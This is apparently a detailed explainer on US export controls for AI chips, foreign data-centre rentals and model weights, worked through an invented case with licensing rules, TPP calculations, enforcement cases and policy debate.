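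An exporter that spots a red flag has to investigate. It may go ahead if it finds a satisfactory explanation. Otherwise it should drop the deal or present the facts to BIS, usually in a licence application. Much of the investigating is therefore left to companies that lose a sale if they find a problem, and the penalties are meant to counter that incentive. A criminal conviction requires proof of a wilful violation, but BIS can generally impose an administrative fine for an honest mistake. A company that learns of a violation must also stop dealing with the item, so it cannot keep servicing a server that someone diverted to China.

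BIS can remove any doubt by telling a company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular transaction needs a licence. Under the August text, only two senior officials can authorise such a notice for foreign-made items. They may give it orally, but written confirmation must follow within two working days. BIS can act before a rule is ready because it does not have to add anything to the control list or consult the public. The company's rivals may remain free to sell the same product. A company that has not received a letter must still follow the ordinary rules. The letters of June 2026 about two Anthropic models raised the separate question of whether remote access is an export.

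### Exceptions and applications

Licence exceptions allow some exports that would otherwise need a licence. An exporter can use one without applying to BIS if it meets all the conditions. It should first check the restrictions that apply to every exception, and may then choose the broadest one that fits. Exceptions mainly lift licence requirements based on the item and its destination. They rarely permit exports that are for a forbidden end use or subject to an embargo, and they never override a denial order against the buyer.

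If no exception fits, the exporter must apply for a licence or abandon the deal. BIS can send the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee and can eventually reach the President.

A licence application's chances depend heavily on the review policy for the item and destination. Officials will probably refuse an application under a presumption of denial, but under case-by-case review they weigh the facts of the transaction. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips still needed a licence, but applications became considerably more likely to succeed. It can therefore be hard to tell from a list of items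 that need licences which exports a government allows.

A licence may come with conditions, and breaking them is itself a violation. Exporters must keep records for five years, including for transactions that needed no licence.

### A chip, a weights file and a chat session

The invented case involves all three. The table assumes that the developer has not published its weights and that no party is under a denial order or on the Entity List.

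| Question | H200 chips to Malaysia | Weights to Ireland | Chat with a customer in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject to the EAR? | Yes, almost certainly even if they come from Taiwan | Yes | The weights are, but they stay in the United States. An ordinary answer is not. |
| Which entry? | 3A090, or 4A090 inside a computer | None since November 2026, so EAR99 | None for an ordinary answer |
| Licence for the destination? | Yes, unless the customer qualifies for the US-company exemption | No | No |
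| Problem with the recipient or use? | The supplier must check the data centre's owners and tenants | None if the developer alone uses the copy | Only if the customer seeks help with a prohibited activity |
| Result | Find an exception or apply to BIS | Send the file and keep records | Provide the service |

The chips need a licence because they are going to Malaysia. Even if Malaysia were removed from the list of destinations that require one, the supplier would still have to find out who was going to rent the chips.

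The weights don't need a licence because BIS repealed the only control-list entry that described them, which leaves them classified as EAR99. They would need one if the developer wanted to send them to a Chinese military intelligence agency, since the end-use rules also cover EAR99 items. If the developer published the weights, they would not be subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which is the first thing to check.

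The chat session usually falls outside the controls at that step too, because the customer receives text, and most text is either public information or unrelated to making or using a controlled item. An answer that revealed controlled, unpublished technology would still be covered, because the technology itself would have left the country. Help with a biological weapon would also be covered, because the developer is a US person and may not knowingly support such a project, even if it sends the customer nothing that appears on any control list.

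## US licences for AI chips and servers

The H200s bound for Malaysia fall under ECCN 3A090, which covers the chips themselves. Servers that contain them fall under 4A090, which covers computers, electronic assemblies and certain components that contain 3A090 chips. BIS created both entries in October 2022, according to *New Export Control Rules Target China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment, Advanced Computing*. Some equipment is classified under a different entry because of another feature, such as encryption. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other entries so that a server maker cannot avoid the chip controls by classifying its product under one of those entries.

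### Measuring a chip

Whether 3A090 covers a chip depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for an operation that multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Datasheets count this as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. An exporter can therefore usually multiply the datasheet's operations per second by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

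The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 750 H100s or H200s have a combined TPP of 12 million, or 16,000 each. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for sparse matrices, in which the chip can skip many of the zeros. The EAR count only dense matrices, so an exporter who used the sparse figure would get a TPP of nearly 32,000 and could apply the wrong rule.

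Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies. Only dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern chips, count towards the area. A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets both conditions in any row of this table.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
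| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H200 is controlled on TPP alone. For weaker chips, control also depends on die size. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 falls under paragraph .a if its die measures 300 square millimetres, under paragraph .b at 500, and under neither at 800. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if the manufacturer neither designs nor markets them for data centres. A separate paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

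These numbers come from the February 2025 text. Law firms' summaries of the November 2026 rule report new destinations and new tests for manufacturers, but no change to the thresholds.

The 2022 version of 3A090 also tested interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others. A powerful chip was not controlled if its connections were slow enough, and Nvidia designed the H800 for Chinese customers to take advantage of this. In October 2023, BIS dropped the bandwidth test and added one for performance density. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that the density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match a restricted one. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries because China was obtaining chips through third countries, according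 to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

### Sales to China since January 2026

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The rule that followed (Federal Register, 2026) took effect on 15 January. It allows case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is below both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. The rule does not mention the 25% fee.

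Several conditions protect American customers. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any US order for advanced chips or take up factory capacity that US customers need. For each product, the total processing performance the exporter ships to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers since launch. If US customers had received a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China and Macau.

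Other conditions concern the buyer. The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military or weapons use, describe the buyer's physical security, and list any remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out the chips may not transfer model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

For every shipment, an independent laboratory must test a sample in the United States to confirm the chip's specifications. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial stake in the sale. This testing closely resembles third-party conformity assessment, except that the laboratory checks that the chip is no more powerful than the exporter claims.

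The case-by-case review policy covers only exports from the United States. Chips shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial. The January text also applied that presumption to sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China, so a firm in Shanghai could have a better chance of getting H200s than its own subsidiary in Malaysia. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that case-by-case review now extends to companies with headquarters in China, so exporters should check the current section 742.6.

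BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year. By 11 May 2026, it had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

### Chinese companies outside China

Since 2023, a company has needed a licence for these chips wherever it operates if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries, known as group D:5, include China and Russia.

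Doubts about this requirement arose in May 2025, when BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that it has since repealed. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says this announcement gave Chinese companies abroad an opening to obtain chips, though it is unclear how many they received. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) said exporters still needed licences to supply these companies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had never suspended it. Data centres that already had the chips could keep using them for the time being.

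In November, BIS read a related restriction on exports "for" a restricted-country company more broadly. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the restriction applies when such a company pays for the chips or rents more than half of a data centre's computing power, even if somebody else receives the shipment. BIS says this was always the law and that companies that broke it should report themselves. A supplier that checked only its direct customer may now have to review past sales.

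### Which destinations need a licence

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 added Malaysia and four other countries, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips to places such as China. This brought the total to about 45 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The others are mainly in country groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5.

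| Destination or buyer | Is a licence needed? | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| China and Macau, for chips that meet the January limits and conditions | Yes | Case by case |
| Other exports to Macau or D:5 countries | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| D:1 and D:4 countries that are not also in D:5 | Yes, apart from some close partners | Presumption of approval |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless BIS has already approved the recipient and every end user | Presumption of approval |
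| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient or end user has a US headquarters or ultimate parent | Case by case |

For the five new countries, BIS considers US national security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's own export controls, and how well it cooperates on enforcement. An applicant can do little about the last two. An application for Singapore also starts from a weaker position than one for Saudi Arabia, which had a presumption of approval in 2023.

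The United Arab Emirates has separate terms because the US eased controls in July 2026. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* lists this change among its announcements. The new data-centre restrictions still apply in the Emirates.

To use the exception for US companies, an exporter must report each month's shipments by the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, the report must name the parties, their ultimate parents and any further end users, and give the product, its TPP and the quantity. BIS would then know where the chips were supposed to go, which could help it decide where to send inspectors.

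The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. A supplier that moves its business from Malaysia to an unlisted country may therefore gain only a few months before that country is listed too.

### Can the 2,000 H200s go to Malaysia?

If a US company owns the data centre, the supplier does not need a licence for the destination, as long as it files the monthly report. It must still ask about the Chinese-owned tenant. If the tenant will rent more than half of the data centre's computing power, BIS will treat the shipment as for the tenant and require a licence. The November rule on data centres also requires a licence if restricted-country companies will have access to a combined TPP of more than 12 million, or 758 H200s. If the 2,000 chips are the only ones in the data centre and the tenant rents 500 of them, the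 supplier may ship without a licence, provided no other restricted-country company is a customer.

If a Malaysian company owns the data centre, the supplier needs a licence whoever the tenants are, and should allow about two months for BIS to process the application. Most licence exceptions are unavailable. One that remains, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, is for making chips and equipment, so it would not help a data centre that only runs them.

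The exception also covers a US "end user", but it is unclear from the summaries whether that includes an American company remotely renting capacity in a Malaysian-owned data centre. The supplier should ask BIS before relying on the exception in such a case.

Chips already on their way on 19 November could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days. Malaysia has its own controls on advanced AI chips, according to the *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* from its trade ministry, MITI. The ministry's directive covers exports, transit and transhipment, so a data centre that later wanted to send the H200s to another country would have to comply with both Malaysian and US law.

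### Designers, foundries and packagers

A Chinese company that cannot buy an H200 might design its own chip and have a foundry in another country make it. Foundries manufacture chips from other companies' designs, and packagers assemble and test them. The foundry and packager may not know how powerful the finished chip will be, and the customer has a reason to understate its performance.

Since January 2025, BIS has presumed that any logic chip a foundry or packager exports is a data-centre chip under 3A090.a if it is made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or with non-planar transistors. The presumption covers many chips unrelated to AI, so the manufacturer needs a way to overcome it.

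The foundry can rely on a BIS-approved designer's statement of the chip's performance. A designer can also qualify as "authorized" if it is headquartered in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, has no parent in a restricted country, and agrees to supply information about itself. Under the December 2025 text of BIS's *Part 743*, the foundry reports that information to BIS every quarter, along with the number of chips it has sold to the designer.

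Alternatively, a foundry or approved packager can overcome the presumption if the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029 (the text gives no figure for 2028). The manufacturer can check the count without relying on the designer by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, a 250-square-millimetre die would have at most 25 billion.

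The November 2026 rule removed the transistor option for designers with a location or ultimate parent in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in the five new countries. Previously, a foundry in Taiwan could have shipped a 25-billion-transistor chip for a Malaysian designer based on the transistor count. A company headquartered in Malaysia cannot become "authorized", so the foundry must now treat the chip as 3A090.a unless the designer has BIS approval.

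The rule also requires foundries and packagers to get a licence to send 3A090.a chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for Israeli designers because Israel is not a qualifying country. A legitimate Israeli start-up faces much the same obstacle as a front company for a Chinese buyer until BIS approves it.

### Enforcement

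The Applied Materials settlement concerned chipmaking equipment, but the main cases about AI chips are criminal prosecutions. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling scheme. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. That same day, Trump decided to let China buy H200s. The new policy offered only a chance of a licence, and the smugglers had no licence, so the plea still made sense legally.

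The Super Micro charges, still unproven, involve about 15 times as much money. Prosecutions cover only the schemes that investigators find, so they cannot show what share of restricted chips gets through. A rise in prosecutions could mean more smuggling or better policing.

The Chip Security Act, backed by some members of Congress, would require chips to include security mechanisms that help enforce export controls. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) opposes this, calling the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Its members have a stake, since they would have to build the mechanisms, but the objection deserves a technical answer because hardware flaws are much harder to fix after sale than errors in paperwork.

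### Do chip controls slow rivals down?

Supporters of chip controls argue that restricting the supply of chips limits competition because training a frontier model takes so many of them. The invented case supports this argument. Running constantly at peak 8-bit speed, 2,000 H200s would need about 2.4 years to perform the 3 × 10^26 operations used to train the American developer's model. If the 880,000 chips that BIS approved for China were all H200s, they could in theory do it in two days. Real training is slower, and no company would get all the chips, but the difference is so large that BIS's licensing decisions matter far more than a few smuggled shipments.

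Smaller runs are harder to prevent. The same 2,000 chips could reach 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about a month at full speed. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report, and the model competed with leading American models of the time. Nvidia designed the H800 to pass the 2022 bandwidth test, so DeepSeek's success is stronger evidence of the gap in that rule than of a flaw in the stricter one that replaced it. Opponents of controls nevertheless often cite it as proof that controls fail. Efficient training methods also benefit companies with more chips, because those companies can use the methods to train larger models.

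The chip industry objects to the controls on economic grounds. SIA (2025) said in March that the industry earned about 70% of its revenue from overseas customers and invested about 20% of revenue in research and development. If that ratio held, $10 billion in lost sales would mean $2 billion less for research and development. However, these figures cover the whole semiconductor industry, and manufacturers can often sell chips barred from China to other buyers. The January rule requires exporters to put American orders first, which implies that advanced chips may be scarce. While supply is short, controls on AI chips probably cost manufacturers less than the industry's overall figures suggest.

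The US government argues that selling the H200 will "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", in the words of Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS (BIS, 2026). Chinese developers who use American chips also have less reason to help improve Chinese ones. This is plausible, but the same chips would help them train better models now. The first months of the policy provide no evidence either way, because none of the approved chips had shipped by May.

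Chip controls also work only on rivals that have no other source of chips. Chinese companies can rent advanced chips in other countries, which is why the November rule covers data centres, and they can buy Chinese chips. Stricter controls give Chinese manufacturers a more reliable market, which could make the controls less effective over time. A policy that slows China for two years might therefore seem useful to someone who expects dangerous AI within that time, but counterproductive to someone who expects it in twenty years.

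Amodei's case for these controls depends on the shorter timescale and on American companies using their lead to be more careful, which the chip rules do not require. The developer in the invented case could spend the extra time testing its model more thoroughly or training the next one.

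## US licences for renting out computing power abroad

A company barred from buying an advanced chip can often rent one in another country. For years BIS treated such rentals as a service outside its rules. Its cloud computing guidance stated that supplying computational capacity "would not be subject to the EAR" because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

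Chinese companies made wide use of computing power rented abroad. As controls on sales to China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In ChinaTalk's January 2025 discussion *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. The Wall Street Journal later put the cost of 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance's use in Malaysia at more than $2.5 billion, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026). Blackwell is the Nvidia generation after Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200.

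BIS first responded with warnings in May 2025, telling suppliers to treat it as a red flag if a data centre would train AI models for companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries, because the models might serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. A foreign company that did such training could be added to the Entity List, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. As far as most of the industry could tell, training an ordinary commercial model for a Chinese customer still needed no licence.

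### The 12 million limit

Section 744.24 of the EAR, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips or servers to certain data centres outside the United States. The licence requirement applies if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted-country companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" (the sum of the chips' individual performance ratings). No licence exceptions are available, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

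National Law Review calculated how much hardware it takes to exceed the limit:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP each | Smallest number above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

In the invented case, 700 H200s have an aggregate TPP of about 11.1 million and 800 have about 12.7 million. The Malaysian data centre can therefore rent 700 of its 2,000 chips to the Chinese-owned company without a licence under section 744.24, but not 800. The supplier may still need a licence to ship the chips to Malaysia.

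The older rule, section 744.23, concerns tenants that use more than half of a data centre's computing power. The same 700 chips could still trigger it in a smaller data centre, because they would be 70% of 1,000 chips instead of 35% of 2,000.

TPP measures speed, and none of the law firms' accounts mentions a minimum rental period. Renting 800 H200s for a week therefore appears to exceed the limit, while renting 700 for a year does not, even though the longer rental provides about 46 times as much computing. The purpose also makes little difference. A Chinese company that wants 800 H200s to answer customers' questions is in the same position as one that wants them to train a model.

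The rule does not cover chips in US data centres because nobody has exported them. A Chinese company could still rent chips located in Virginia, but US authorities can more easily investigate an operator there, or order it to stop, than one abroad.

### Linked data centres and indirect customers

BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centres", so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a tenant's chips between two buildings. Data centres are linked if they share work or data so that they function as a unit, and a digital link is enough. However, a company that rents 700 H200s from each of three unconnected operators appears to stay within the limit at each. It could run three separate experiments, but if it combined the sites for a single training run, they would probably count as linked.

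How to count computing power across several tenants is less clear. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track it for each customer group, whereas WilmerHale describes a single total for all restricted-country companies. An operator with two unrelated Chinese tenants, each renting 400 H200s, would be wise to assume that BIS will count all 800 chips together.

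The limit also covers computing that reaches a restricted-country company through someone else. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as saying that this includes computing rented by a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A Singaporean start-up that rented 800 H200s and sold the resulting model in Shanghai could therefore cause a problem for its data centre. The data centre would have to ask its customers about their customers, who may change several times during a lease.

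A foreign manufacturer, such as a German company that builds servers with covered US chips, cannot rely on the de minimis rule if it knows that its servers will go to a restricted use.

### What suppliers and operators must check

Before shipping, a supplier must find out how the data centre screens its customers and be able to show BIS what it learned. The screening must cover whether anyone in Macau or an arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS included ownership and control to stop companies avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

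Law firms disagree about which customers the licence requirement covers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says it covers companies under Chinese ownership or control. Katten and WilmerHale say it depends on the location of the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent. A company headquartered in Singapore would be a difficult case if a Chinese investor owned 49% of it but appointed the board. The supplier should at least learn about the investor during its checks.

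If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier then has to resolve the doubt or get a licence. Selling to an operator that promises its customers confidentiality is therefore risky, even if none of those customers is Chinese.

The obligations continue after delivery. Suppose the Chinese-owned tenant starts with 700 H200s and later asks for 800. BIS regards the change to a restricted use as a transfer within Malaysia, so the operator must get a licence before agreeing, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in importing them. US companies are exempt from the licence requirement for Malaysia, but not from this one. A supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient about these obligations, according to National Law Review (2026).

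Katten recommend that operators' contracts prohibit resale to companies from restricted countries and reserve the right to audit customers and suspend or terminate their access. They also advise lenders to check export compliance before financing a data centre. A bank that refuses a loan could prevent a risky project that BIS would never have heard about.

### Existing customers and recommender systems

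Data centres that already provided computing power above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, not just apply for one. BIS took an average of 62 days per application in 2025, so an operator that applies after about 17 December could easily miss the deadline. An operator that continues without a licence risks future export restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA, and these could leave it unable to buy new chips.

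Computing power is exempt if customers use it only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, as online shops and social media companies do. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer, the computing power and the checks it made. For example, a Chinese video company could rent 5,000 H200s to choose which clips its users see, but it would lose the exemption if it used any of those chips to generate clips or captions.

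Even this exemption is uncertain, because BIS's introduction to the rule conflicts with the rule's text. In the introduction, BIS indicates that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but will then need a licence. Courts generally give a regulation's text priority over its introduction, but Katten still advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before using it.

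### What can 758 chips train?

The limit is low compared with the 26.9 million TPP a year that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy without a licence, but it is high enough to train a useful model.

Dividing TPP by the bit length gives the speed at the limit:

12,000,000 trillion ÷ 16 = 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations per second

About 758 H200s reach this speed in theory. If they achieve 40% of it in practice, they perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second, or roughly 2.3 × 10^24 operations over ninety days (about 7.8 million seconds).

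The table assumes that all the chips work on one model without interruption. Some developers train partly with 8-bit operations, which are twice as fast on these chips but can make training less stable.

| | 16-bit operations | 8-bit operations |
|---|---|---|
| Total after 90 days | 2.3 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| Time to reach 10^25, the EU's threshold for systemic risk | About 13 months | About 6 months |
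| Time to reach 3 × 10^26, as in the invented case | About 32 years | About 16 years |

A tenant just below the limit therefore could not train a model like the American developer's, but it could train a much smaller one or adapt an existing open-weight model. The limit does much less to prevent adaptation, because adapting a model usually takes a small fraction of the computation used to train the original.

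### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

The best public evidence of which chips Chinese developers were using came out on 12 November 2026, four days before BIS released the rule. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, reported finding traces of Blackwell chips in six open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. These chips need a licence for export to China, and no licence for the four companies is publicly known.

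His method relies on the random numbers that developers assign to a model's weights before training. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* explains that the software generates these numbers from a starting number, called a seed, and divides the work among the chip's processing units. Hopper chips have 132 units, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152 depending on the version, so the same seed arranges the numbers differently on different chips. Training changes most weights, but some keep their original values, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training data.

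DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and hardware layout for ones that reproduced the surviving values. He then tested the results on weights he had left out of the search, which guards against finding a pattern by chance. He also applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time, according to Financial Express.

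The evidence is strongest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A real B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of weights that DePue selected, while an H100 reproduced none. A specially configured AMD chip can imitate Blackwell's layout, but AMD and Nvidia chips round some numbers differently. Of 377 surviving values that would differ between the two, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. DePue could not use this test to rule out AMD chips for the other five models, though he thinks their use very unlikely.

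DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he doesn't name, confirmed the results. By mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026).

A developer could also set a model's initial weights on one type of chip and train it on another. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes the report's warning that the findings "do not establish where the chips were located" or whether anyone violated export controls. The chips could have been rented in a Malaysian data centre or smuggled into China.

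Smuggling chips and renting them abroad are both plausible routes. In July, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Blackwell chips and of using others in Thailand. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reports that the research organisation Epoch AI found trade figures consistent with smugglers sending more than $3 billion worth of advanced chips to China through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025. Section 744.24 might stop the rentals, but it is less likely to stop smuggling, which was already illegal.

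DePue estimates that V4-Flash needed 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwell chips for six to eight weeks, though he has little confidence in the figure. If 1,500 chips took six weeks or 1,000 took eight, then 333 B200s, just below the new limit, could do the same work in about six months. He thinks two of the largest models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each needed thousands of chips for two to three months. If that meant 3,000 chips for ten weeks, 333 would need about 90 weeks, by which time the model would probably be out of date.

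### Can BIS regulate a rental?

BIS argues that companies were using foreign data centres to get around its existing restrictions, and calls the new control "a logical extension" of them. This is persuasive as policy, since a rented chip can train the same model as a purchased one. But one reason to regulate rentals less strictly is that an operator can cut off a tenant, whereas a seller cannot take back a chip. The rule partly reflects this difference by letting a Chinese company rent 333 B200s abroad without a licence, although BIS would presumably refuse to let it buy even one.

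The legal basis is less secure. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule without the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. The bill would give BIS power over foreign adversaries' use of technology through cloud services. BIS previously supported it, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

BIS has a good legal case for requiring licences for new shipments. The Export Control Reform Act lets it restrict exports of chips according to their use, and renting them out is a use. Because the Act also covers changes of use within a foreign country, BIS can reasonably require a licence when an operator takes on a large Chinese tenant. Its case is weakest for tenants who predate the rule, because neither the chips nor their use has changed. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition operators would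 violate by continuing to serve those tenants after the 90 days.

Companies have even more reason to object to BIS's claim that section 744.23 has applied to a data centre's main tenant since 2023. BIS had said in its own guidance that cloud services were outside the EAR, and on 14 November, two days before the rule came out, Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reported that renting Blackwell chips abroad appeared to be legal. BIS could reply that the guidance covered the service, while the 2023 rule covered the shipment. A supplier that relied on the guidance might find that distinction hard to see, and could now face a fine.

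Congress could settle much of this. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority and let it decide which rentals to allow. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act would remove that discretion by banning remote use by China. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass before then, alone or as part of another law.

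## The US control on model weights, made in 2025 and removed in 2026

In January 2025, the Biden administration added the weights of the most powerful closed AI models to the US control list. The entry, ECCN 4E091, was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an adversary who copied a model's architecture could not use the model without its weights, and could not train new ones without thousands of advanced chips. Someone with the weights could also remove the developer's safeguards more easily, and after one leak, further copies would be hard to stop.

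### What the entry covered

The entry covered the weights, which it called "parameters", of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Developers had to count the operations used in the main training run and in any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and prepare data.

A technical note shows how to count the operations needed to train a simple network with N parameters. Each piece of training data takes 2N operations for the forward pass and 4N for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6ND operations. By this formula, a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 100 trillion pieces of text would need 3 × 10^26 operations, the figure in the invented case.

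Training a small model on a large model's answers did not avoid the threshold. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it too. If the developer in the invented case used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a smaller model mainly on its large model's answers, the official total would exceed 3.2 × 10^26, and the entry would also cover the small model.

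BIS chose training compute as its measure because it generally rises with performance and because developers decide on it before training starts. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weaker models were already on servers around the world and available from foreign companies. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

### Open models and weaker closed ones

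Published weights are outside the EAR, and 4E091 also excluded private models built on them if the extra training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher. (BIS's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the entry has 2.5 × 10^25.) For example, if an open model had taken 8 × 10^25 operations to train, the entry would not cover a private version with 2 × 10^25 added, but it would cover one with 3 × 10^25 added.

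The second exclusion was for closed models weaker than the best open one. A closed model was exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best open model on a range of common benchmarks. If matching the best open model took 2 × 10^26 operations, the effective threshold would double. BIS thought nobody would steal a closed model when a better one was free. It knew of no open model above 10^26 in January 2025, so this exclusion initially had no effect.

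### Licences and the exception for trusted companies

Exporting covered weights required a licence for every destination, even Canada. BIS would presume denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 partners. The 18 included Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, but only ten of the EU's 27 members, among them Ireland and Germany.

A licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization let companies headquartered in the listed countries keep weights anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, provided the storage met BIS's security conditions. Where a company was headquartered therefore mattered more than where the weights were kept. An American company could have kept its weights in Malaysia, but it could not have used the exception to sell a copy to a Brazilian company's subsidiary in Dublin.

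AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the rule, sets out the storage conditions. The data centre had to meet US government standards for highly sensitive systems, and an accredited independent assessor had to confirm this every year. It needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a response within 15 minutes, and its server rooms could not have windows. Staff with access had to pass vetting, and anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or military could not have unescorted access.

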